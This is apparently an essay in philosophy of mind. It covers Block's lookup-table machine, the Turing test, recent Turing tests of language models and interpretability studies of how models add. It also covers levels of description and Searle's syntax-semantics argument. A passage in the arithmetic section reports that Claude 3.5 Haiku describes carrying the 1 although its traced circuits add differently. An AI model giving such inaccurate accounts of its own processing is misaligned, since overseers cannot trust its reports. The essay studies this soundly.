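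A second design stores replies in a tree. If the interrogator opens with "Do you play chess?", the stored reply might be "Not since my brother cheated." The tree then has a separate branch for each thing the interrogator could type next, such as "How did he cheat?" or "Do you still speak to him?", and each branch holds one reply.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy sketched the idea in 1956. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) quotes their remark that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition without reflecting "our usual intuitive concept of thinking". Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present it as a decisive objection to the test.

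### How big the table would be

Take a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a conversation of 1,000 words. Each position in the conversation allows 20,000 choices, so the number of possible strings is

20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ (10⁴·³⁰¹)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰¹.

Most of the strings are gibberish, and the tree needs far fewer entries because only the interrogator's choices multiply. If the interrogator types half of the words, about 10²¹⁵⁰ possibilities remain. Limiting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, as Block suggests, reduces this to about 10¹⁴⁶⁵. His own rough estimate for an hour's test is 10¹⁵⁰⁰, based on a hundred sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful candidates for each. All of these figures far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰.

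### Why a machine nobody could build still matters

Block argued against defining intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant the possession of thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else.

He had made the definition as strong as he could before attacking it. He left out a human judge because judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords, so any sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The definition also requires only a capacity, so it covers people who are paralysed and people who choose to act stupid.

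The usual arguments against behaviourism do not refute this definition. Putnam's perfect pretenders are a counterexample to behaviourism about pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block's machine is a counterexample to the definition because it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet in his words it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

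The definition is a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a merely possible exception refutes it, as with strong AI. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, it would be a mistake to define having a heart as having kidneys, because we can imagine an animal with only one of the two. Block's machine therefore has to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction, but nobody has to be able to build it.

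A behaviourist could retreat to the claim that, as a law of psychology, nothing without intelligence can converse sensibly. Block answered that physics, not psychology, prevents the table from existing. In a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit inside a head, and human psychology could be just as it is here. This refutes the supposed law of psychology, but it is a much weaker objection to the more modest claim that, given the physics we have, sensible conversation is a reliable sign of intelligence.

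Another objection is that the machine doesn't have the capacity, since it runs out after an hour. Block replied that people run out too, and nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. The objector can say that people *would* go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired or died. This is probably true, but the objector then has to distinguish the mechanisms that handle language from memory and motivation. That means making claims about what happens inside a person, which behaviourists wanted to avoid.

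Block also relies on the intuition that the table doesn't think, and intuitions about enormous systems deserve suspicion. But this one seems safer than the intuition that nothing in the Chinese Room understands Chinese, because Searle left his program unspecified. However long its list is, Block's machine only looks up the conversation so far and copies out a line.

### A result that suits computationalists

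The table and Aunt Bertha give equally good answers by different procedures. A behaviourist has to treat them alike, but a computationalist can say that Aunt Bertha carries out the computations that constitute thinking and the table does not. Block's argument therefore supports the computationalist's claim that how an answer is produced matters.

Searle concluded that no program is sufficient for understanding, whereas Block, as Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, concluded that a *trivial* symbol manipulator could pass the Turing test. Block even held that some systems made of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent, provided the causal relations among their states mirrored those among ours.

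He thought beings could be intelligent even if their minds worked differently from ours. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. Refusing to call them intelligent, he said, would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out only the table's kind of processing. He said the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps involves general principles of learning and problem solving, but admitted that he could not say much more about it. So computationalists can learn from him that the program matters, but not which programs are the right ones.

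Some functionalists had defended their theory by saying that inner differences with no effect on behaviour cannot matter to the mind, and Block wanted to take that defence away. Near the end of the paper he went further and suggested that a robot that deduced all your responses from a description of your psychology would arguably not be thinking. Shieber found this hard to distinguish in spirit from Searle's position, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that the suggestion went too far.

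### Borrowed intelligence and endless sums

One response to the machine is that its answers do reflect plenty of intelligence, but the intelligence of whoever built the table. Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant games against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Those games are no evidence that the man is good at chess.

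Block would credit a machine with its own intelligence if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, even though people designed it. Such a machine would produce answers that its designers never thought of, and its intelligence would be its own just as ours is, although our parents did much to produce ours. He also pointed out that a table that arose by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent than a programmed one, although nobody would have thought up its lines. The programmed table seems intelligent because of the people who programmed it, but its processing is too elementary for it to be intelligent.

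Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses arithmetic to separate general methods from stored answers. A Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of any two numbers. No finite book can list the infinitely many pairs, so a rulebook that always answers correctly must contain a method. A table of sums for every pair of numbers of up to forty digits needs 10⁸⁰ entries, about one for each atom in the observable universe. Column addition works for numbers of any length and needs only 200 entries, which give the sum of each pair of digits with and without a carry. In Choi's terms, a system memorises if its description grows with the number of its outputs, and knows if its description stays the same size while its outputs increase without limit.

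This does not refute Block, because an interrogator can type only finitely many sums in an hour. Choi accepts that the challenge appears to survive for conversations of limited length, and relies instead on the physical size of the table. The definition of knowing also oddly implies that a circuit that correctly adds any two numbers of a fixed width does not know addition, since wider numbers would need a bigger circuit. Still, the argument shows that an actual machine that can add whatever long numbers it is given has not stored the sums in advance.

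Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, argues against Block that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. One possible failing in that behaviour is the machine's ignorance of anything that happened after the programmers finished the tape. Block replied to that suggestion that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe would know nothing of recent events either. A behaviourist would have to find a failure in what the machine says that no intelligent speaker could share, and Block designed the machine so that no such failure would occur within the hour.

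### What behaviour is evidence for

Shieber illustrates the disagreement about the Turing test with two schoolboys. Peter coughs and stays in bed, and a friend says he is faking a cold. That could be true, because a cold has a hidden cause. Pietro chats for an hour in perfect Italian, and the friend says he is faking fluency. That is silly, because speaking like that is what fluency is. Block's machine gives us a reason to think intelligence is more like a cold than like fluency. But conversation can still be good evidence of a mind, as a cough is good evidence of a cold, without being the same thing as having a mind.

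Shieber tried to calculate how good the evidence is. He took an estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information and raised it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations a table has to cover, so even 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage would cover only about 670 bits of conversation. At roughly five bits per English word, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

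One successful conversation could be luck, so Shieber would run many. If a machine replied sensibly in more than three-quarters of 1,000 conversations drawn at random from all possible conversations, the probability that it could handle fewer than half of the full set would be about one in 10²⁷. He grants Block the logical point but claims that it makes no difference in practice. His argument is weakest in relying on random drawing, because real interrogators tend to ask the same things, and a machine with stock answers to common questions could do much better with them than on a random sample. Block mentioned a hybrid of small tables and ELIZA-style tricks.

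The distinction between evidence and nature also helps with the other minds reply to Searle. According to this reply, we know only from other people's behaviour that they understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, we must credit it with understanding too. Searle answered that the question was what he is attributing to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that it could not be just computation and its output, because those can exist without the mental state.

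Searle is right that these are different questions, and Block's table shows how a system could produce at least the output without the mental state. But Searle's answer leaves open when we are entitled to attribute understanding to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what we should do about extraterrestrials who talk with us but do not share our biology, and notes that waiting for a brain scan or a post-mortem may be risky. It also raises the difficulty that if beings who understood language behaved exactly like beings who did not, neither predators nor mates could have told them apart, and natural selection could not have favoured understanding.

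Searle agreed that it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that it worked by running a program. So he treated behaviour as evidence that facts about the mechanism can override. Almost everyone agrees that learning that Aunt Bertha's lines came off a tape would override that evidence. Learning that they came from *some* program would do so only for people who already accept that programs cannot produce understanding. The other minds reply does not prove that a computer that behaves like a person understands, but a sceptic must answer it by saying what is wrong with the mechanism.

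### Turing tests with language models

Machines can now converse well enough to make this a practical matter. Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. If interrogators could not tell them apart, they would pick the machine about half the time. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, and later ran 396 more that lasted fifteen minutes.

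| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Models without it were given some background information and told only to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak program, and they mostly could.

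GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than the real people it competed against. Interrogators were mostly looking for something other than intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. One of their more accurate reasons for picking the human was that the human did not know something any AI should know. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a speaker fits the interrogator's idea of a human. A machine can therefore lose by being too knowledgeable, and winning is weaker evidence of its intelligence than Turing might have hoped.

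The need for a persona also revives the suspicion that the models' intelligence is borrowed from people, because the researchers worked out what would seem human and told the models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models seem better at appearing human than at working out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of this help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received, had it write its own instructions, and added only a rule about the length of its answers. It then played 36 games in Finnish. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, and judges who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were wrong more often than right. The sample is small, so judges with a true success rate of about two in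 three could have produced this result, and the study didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could spot an obvious machine.

Harder versions give less clear results. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system close to a real Aunt Bertha, which imitates one of the researchers using ten years of personal messages. Friends and colleagues preferred it to a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds and picked the real person over it in 13 of 20, but neither result is distinguishable from chance. Machines are still easier to catch in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

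None of the language models in these tests is a table of conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's reckoning, a table of that size could cover conversations of eight or nine words. A typical conversation in the fifteen-minute games had 22 messages. The model may well have memorised many common phrases and exchanges, but it must also have ways of producing replies that work in a vast number of conversations nobody stored in it. So Block's reason for dismissing the table's performance does not apply to the model's.

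That is some evidence of intelligence in Block's sense, but it isn't conclusive. ELIZA isn't a lookup table either. It fits into about two hundred lines of code, yet interrogators took it for the human in almost a quarter of the five-minute games. Many procedures, some much richer than others, could fall between ELIZA's keyword tricks and whatever Aunt Bertha does. To find out which kind a model uses, someone has to trace how it gets from a question to its answer.

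## A person and a language model doing the same sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95, as a competent ten-year-old would. Strong AI needs a criterion for deciding whether the child and the model share a type of cognition, and this sum is small enough for us to compare their steps side by side.

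The child writes one number under the other and starts on the right. Six and nine make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make 9. She cannot finish the tens column until she knows whether the ones column produces a carry.

### A rough size and a last digit

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, which contain many simple units called neurons. A neuron usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for the model from 30 million more interpretable units called features. One feature might be active for numbers that end in 9. They traced how these features affected one another, then tested the results by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

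For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in the model. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The first path can be imprecise, because any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the right answer. No step in this account corresponds to carrying a 1.

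The feature for 6 and 9 is more than a stored answer to this one question, because Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959, the model had to predict the year 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

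Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It described the child's method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a different process. They warn that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what happens in the model. So they could have missed something, perhaps even a routine that does carry. But the swapping experiment shows that the last-digit path affects the answer, and the model's reply is poor evidence that it used any other method.

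### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three other models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models represent a number as a position on several circles at once, like the hands of clocks that take different numbers of steps to go round, mainly 2, 5, 10 and 100. They also represent the number's size along a straight line, and a circle combined with a line makes a helix. On this account, a model adds by setting each hand to the first number and turning it through the angle for the second.

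| Steps in the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, after full turns | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 (odd) |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the hands were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so the smaller circles help to tell 95 from 94 and 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix from the representation of a number in one model, GPT-J, did about as much damage as removing the whole representation. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and their account fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models.

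Later work has filled in part of that step for Llama. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle of twelve on which it represents the months. It does the addition using the same circles that it uses for ordinary sums. Much of the adding happens in 28 neurons in a single layer. Switching those off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. However, to steer the model's answers through the circles alone, they had to amplify the signal about tenfold. *A Geometric Calculator Inside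 a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

These results fit the two paths in Claude fairly well. A position on the circle of ten is a last digit, and the large circle or the line could supply a rough size. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B add three longer numbers, of ten digits each, and found that something like carrying returns in a graded form. They define a carry potential for each column, which for the tens column of a two-digit sum is the total of the ones digits divided by ten. In 36 + 59 that is 15/10 = 1.5, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with some noise and then rounds down. In 36 + 53 the potential is 0.9, so a small upward error would produce a false carry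 and the answer 99 instead of 89. The model's errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number.

So nobody has found a single method that all language models use to add, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account as still open. But the findings show that at least some models reach 95 without doing what the child does.

### Levels of description

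Whether that difference matters depends on how we describe the two adders. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, separated three levels of description, which the course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrate with his example of a cash register. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. The register computes addition, which obeys certain laws. For instance, adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the items makes no difference. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and the procedure it follows, such as starting from the smallest digits and carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. The implementation level concerns the wires and transistors.

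The child and Claude match at the computational level and differ in implementation, so the dispute is about the algorithmic level. Even the computational match requires some idealisation. GPT-J got only 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, so strictly speaking it computes a function slightly different from addition. When a child gets a sum wrong, we say the child was adding and made a mistake. Whether we can say the same of GPT-J depends on whether it contains an adding procedure that sometimes goes wrong.

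Marr had earlier distinguished four levels in a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976). He put an extra level between the algorithm and the hardware, at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. The Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar idea central to his account of what psychology has to explain.

A program is ultimately made up of basic operations that the machine performs without following any further program. Pylyshyn called these operations, together with the ways a system stores and retrieves information, the system's functional architecture. We explain the basic operations by physics or biology, and everything built from them by the program. Pylyshyn points out in *What is Cognitive Science?* that computers routinely do arithmetic in binary, using special operations that nobody learns at school. To model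 how people do arithmetic, we would first have to find out what the mind's basic operations are, which Pylyshyn considered the most fundamental problem in cognitive science.

The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same algorithm and build it from the same basic operations. Block's lookup table is at most weakly equivalent to Aunt Bertha. The philosopher Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a more formal test for whether two procedures follow the same algorithm. Their intermediate states must pair one to one, so that whenever one procedure goes from one state to the next, the other goes between the paired states. The two parity machines fail this test because,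 after two 1s, the machine with a running total is in a new state, 2, while the two-state machine has returned to its starting state, EVEN.

The basic operations matter as well. When adding 6 and 9, one child remembers that the answer is 15, while another starts at 9 and counts up six. Both then write 5 and carry 1, so their work on paper looks identical. But if remembering the sum is a basic operation for the first child, and the second has to run a counting program to get it, the two are not strongly equivalent.

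### Times and errors

Since these procedures give the same answer, 95, psychologists look for side effects of the processing, such as the time it takes, to tell them apart. Pylyshyn asks why a calculator takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, yet adds large numbers as fast as small ones. The explanation has to refer to the methods the calculator uses for each operation.

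In 1972 the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first-graders adding two single-digit numbers. The times fitted a procedure in which the child starts from the larger number and counts up one at a time by the amount of the smaller, taking about 0.4 seconds per count. Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but by only about 0.02 seconds for each unit, which is much faster than anyone can count silently. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults almost always recall the answer and fall back on counting about one time in twenty. A single procedure that ran twenty times faster than the children's would give the same average increase.

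Averages can also mislead us about children. In 1987 Robert Siegler asked children aged roughly five to eight, after each sum, how they had done it. Their average times again fitted the pattern expected from counting up from the larger number, but the children reported using that method on only 36% of the sums. On the rest they remembered the answer, guessed, counted up from one or broke the sum into easier parts.

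Pylyshyn had another reason for caution. When people memorise a map and then imagine looking from one place on it to another, they take longer if the places are farther apart. Many psychologists concluded that mental images are laid out in some kind of inner space. Pylyshyn and colleagues asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and another coming on elsewhere, and the relation between time and distance disappeared. He argued that the original pattern came from what people know about looking across a map. He called patterns that change with what people believe or are trying to do cognitively penetrable, and such patterns do not reveal the architecture.

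When people add larger numbers in their heads, they struggle with carrying. In 2000 the psychologists Fürst and Hitch found that a second task demanding attention disrupted mental sums more when the sums had more carries. A language model that answers in one go uses the same layers, and so the same number of steps, for 36 + 59 as for 32 + 51, which has no carry. That is some evidence against strong equivalence with a person, but it isn't decisive, because the time a person takes could come from memory or attention rather than extra steps in the procedure.

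Accuracy is another way to rank sums by difficulty. Carries matter for models too, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that neither the number of carries nor the length of the longest carry chain is enough to rank sums by difficulty.

The particular mistakes are more informative. A child who writes 815 for 36 + 59 has almost certainly worked in columns and written down both digits of 15. The answer 85 is harder to interpret. A child who forgets to carry would get it, but so would a system with Claude's two paths if its rough estimate were 88, because 85 is the nearest number ending in 5. Telling the two apart would take many sums. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small and never affects 32 + 51, which has no carry. A bad estimate could be too high or too low, and could also turn the answer to 32 + 51 from 83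 into 73 or 93.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributes most of the errors that large models make on long sums to two causes, which account for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model either misaligns the two numbers or gets a borderline carry wrong, carrying when the digits add up to 9 or failing to carry when they add up to 10. Confusing 9 with 10 is an expected error for a system that estimates a carry potential, but not for a person who carries by rule. The borderline errors therefore fit the graded carrying that Wen and colleagues describe, although their evidence comes from a much smaller model.

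### Thinking aloud

Intermediate steps are the most direct evidence. Newell and Simon looked for this evidence around 1960 with the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they had written with J. C. Shaw. GPS compares its current state with its goal, picks a difference between them, and searches for a rule that reduces it. If it can't apply the rule yet, it makes doing so a new goal.

*GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* compares a record of the program's steps with the words of an engineering student who was thinking aloud. The student had to turn (R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q · P) using twelve rules. He did not know that this was a problem in logic. He called the symbols "horseshoes", "dots" and "tildes", and talked about wanting to get rid of a horseshoe, much as GPS generated the goal of removing one. The two records matched closely in some places but not in others. At one point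 the student remarked that he should have applied a rule to only one side of the expression, and GPS had no means of looking back in this way.

Searle cites this 1963 paper for the claim that computers and people have exactly the same kind of cognition. He liked the claim's straightforwardness and made it his target. The comparison did try to go beyond matching answers, but one student's protocol is weak evidence for so large a claim. The task also suits Searle's argument surprisingly well, because the student was following rules for shapes whose meaning he did not know. A perfect match would have shown that GPS manipulates symbols as a person does when the person doesn't understand them.

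Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory instead of observing its causes. K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied that what people say while working on a problem is more trustworthy than what they say when asked to explain themselves later. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is a later explanation, and so the less trustworthy kind. With a language model, though, researchers can alter the intermediate states directly, which psychologists can rarely do with people.

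### How finely to describe an adder

This evidence helps only if we have decided how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. The child's procedure and Claude's match under some descriptions but not others.

| Description | Who fits it |
|---|---|
| Gives the sum of two numbers | The child, Claude, a pocket calculator |
| Gets the last digit from memorised sums of single digits | The child, Claude |
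| Carries a 1 from the ones to the tens | The child |
| Remembers 6 + 9 instead of counting up | Some children |

Whether two adders use the same method depends on how finely the method is described, which philosophers call the problem of grain. Almost any two adders match if the description is coarse enough, but no two people do if it is fine enough, and Siegler's results suggest that even one child may add differently from one sum to the next. Even rotation and schoolbook digits are related, since Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a generalised helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

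Models may also switch methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula to how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. The formula worked for two models but failed for Gemini Pro, perhaps because that model uses different algorithms for different lengths. It fitted all three when the prompt made them work through the digits by a prescribed method. So "Does the model add like a person?" may be as ill-defined a question as "How does the child add?"

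Pylyshyn answers that we should describe a procedure down to the basic operations of the architecture and no further. This rule is principled, but we do not yet know what the mind's basic operations are. If they differ between people, the rule also implies that two people doing the same sum may not share strictly the same type of cognition.

Buller doubts that behaviour alone could ever settle the matter. If one algorithm produces the right answers, indefinitely many others do too, and we can't just choose the simplest, because the brain is not always efficient. When people check whether a digit was on a short list they have just memorised, their reaction times suggest that they scan to the end of the list even after finding the digit. Buller argues that processing times can favour one algorithm over another only if kinds of computational state correspond to kinds of brain state. We can count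 an algorithm's steps, but to convert steps into seconds we need some reason to think that steps of the same kind take similar times. If Buller is right, psychologists cannot work out the program before studying the brain.

### Whether brains really do the same thing in different ways

The choice of grain also affects Putnam's argument that creatures with different brains can share a mental state. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers describe hunger so coarsely that people and octopuses both have it, but describe brains so finely that no two species have the same brain state. When both are described at the same grain, much of the apparent multiple realisation disappears. Bechtel and Mundale added that neuroscientists identify corresponding brain areas across species, partly by what those areas do, and use findings in monkeys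 to work out how human brains function. That practice would make little sense if each species did the same mental work in a quite different way.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter test, under which two things realise the same kind differently only if they do the same job in *relevantly* different ways. A corkscrew with a lever and one with two wings pass this test, but steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design fail because the metal does not affect how they pull the cork. The differences must also go beyond ordinary variation between individuals. They concluded that convincing cases of multiple realisation among minds are much rarer than functionalists assume.

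By this test, the child and Claude are a good case of multiple realisation if the kind in question is adding, but they aren't a case of it if the kind is adding by carrying, because Claude apparently doesn't add that way. A functionalist who wants them to share a type of cognition has to choose the broader kind, adding, and then show that psychology has a use for it.

Functionalists can reply that coarse kinds are justified by what they explain. For example, anyone who adds up a bill correctly gets the same total whatever the order of the items, and we can explain this without knowing how they add. Carrie Figdor argued in 2010 that neuroscience itself supports multiple realisation, since different brain structures can perform the same function. Functionalists can also reply that successful comparisons between monkeys and people show at most that related animals have similar brains, which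 is no evidence about silicon.

A supporter of strong AI can also reply that the thesis requires only that anything running the right program *would* have a mind, which could be true even if every mind so far has depended on much the same kind of brain. This reply is legitimate, but Putnam's case for functionalism relied on actual species, and without examples among them functionalists lose one of their main reasons for thinking that the material doesn't matter.

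### The same steps with and without understanding

If researchers established that a machine was strongly equivalent to a person for some task, it should make the same errors as the person and have more difficulty with the same problems. Psychologists could then use it as a model of how people think, and a computationalist would have excellent grounds for saying that the two share a type of cognition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses a weaker standard. It treats attributions of understanding as claims about a system's internal organisation, and cites Llama's reuse of one adding mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as an example of organisation that supports them.

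Searle would not accept either conclusion. He wrote that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and that we say it knows how to add only because we extend our own purposes to our tools. His verdict would be the same if the machine carried digits, hesitated and made mistakes like a schoolchild. Pylyshyn considered it a great discovery that a process could reason about meaningful things without knowing what they mean, whereas Searle treated the same fact as the objection. In a paper presented at a 2005 event in Pylyshyn's honour, Harnad partly sided with Searle, denying that cognition can be *all* computation.

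The schoolbook method can illustrate Searle's point. A teacher could replace the ten digits with unfamiliar shapes and teach someone the table of single-digit sums and the rule for carrying, without mentioning numbers. With enough practice, this person might go through the same steps as the child, using the same basic operations and the same kind of brain. The two would then be strongly equivalent for this task, but only the child would know that she was adding.

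A computationalist can answer that the equivalence is too narrow. The child can also count out 95 marbles, notice that 950 is far too much to pay for two toys priced at 36 and 59, and explain why carrying works. Someone who had learned only the shapes could do none of this, so their programs differ once a wider range of tasks is considered. But to count marbles, the child needs more than rules for shapes, because she has to see and handle the marbles and connect her numerals with them.

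## A robot, a language model and the meaning of symbols

Searle built a general argument against strong AI on the difference between following rules for shapes and knowing what the shapes mean. In 1990 Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set it out as three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
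3. Syntax by itself does not constitute semantics and is not sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

The first axiom restates what a program is. To illustrate the second, Searle describes thinking about a presidential election. Words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them. A few of his opponents deny that minds have contents beyond symbol manipulation, but most accept both axioms, so the argument depends on the third.

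Searle defends axiom 3 by saying that the Chinese Room demonstrated it and that, at one level, it is true by definition. The first defense has the same gap as the Chinese Room argument, since the man's ignorance shows only that *he* gets no meaning from the symbols. The second may establish only that syntax and semantics are different notions, and we can't learn from a definition whether the right symbol manipulation is enough for meaning. Heat and the motion of molecules are different notions too, yet a gas gets hotter when its molecules move faster.

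### Two parodies

*Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) answered Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. The Churchlands agreed that the Chinese Room does not understand Chinese, but they denied that Searle could know axiom 3 to be true. Classical AI research was a bet that the right manipulation of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same cognitive states that people have. Assuming axiom 3 means assuming that the bet is lost, and by their estimate the axiom already contains 90 percent of the conclusion.

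They made their point with a parallel argument about light. A few months later the philosopher David Chalmers, then at Indiana University, posted another parallel argument, about cakes, to an internet discussion group (Chalmers, 1990, *No more Chinese rooms, please?*).

| | Minds | Light | Cakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are syntactic | Electricity and magnetism are forces | Recipes are syntactic |
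| Axiom 2 | Minds have semantics | Light is essentially luminous | Cakes are crumbly |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax is not sufficient for semantics | Forces are not sufficient for luminance | Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness |
| Conclusion | Programs are not sufficient for minds | Electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light | Following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake |

The parody about light is an objection to axiom 3, and the one about cakes is an objection to the step from the axioms to the conclusion.

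The Churchlands imagine a critic putting the argument about light to James Clerk Maxwell in the 1860s, soon after he proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic supports axiom 3 by waving a magnet in a dark room, an example Pinker later borrowed. The frequency of the magnet's waves is about 10¹⁵ times too low for the eye to detect. Maxwell could have said that the room was full of light too feeble to see, but people would have laughed at him. His best reply would have been that axiom 3 begged the question, that the dark room showed nothing about the nature of light, and that only further research would settle the matter. The Churchlands think supporters of AI should say the same about the Chinese Room. They also recall Bishop Berkeley, who found it unintelligible that waves in the air could by themselves be sound.

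Searle replied that the two cases differ because electromagnetic radiation has physical effects that scientists can investigate, whereas symbols, as symbols, can only cause the next step of the program while the machine is running. He concluded that there is nothing further to discover about 0s and 1s. To illustrate axiom 3, which he regarded as a logical truth, he asked readers to suppose that some undetectable Chinese thinking really is going on in the room. The man gets bored and decides to read the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Searle held that nothing in the symbols could settle which of these the system is thinking about, because the symbols have no meaning of their own.

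The chess reading is harder to get than he suggests. Claude Shannon calculated in the 1940s that a message in a simple cipher, in which each letter stands for another, usually has only one sensible English reading once it is about thirty letters long. To read years of Chinese conversation as legal chess, the man would need a code that changed arbitrarily from one symbol to the next, and then the chess would come from the code. A rich program therefore rules out nearly every interpretation that anyone would take seriously.

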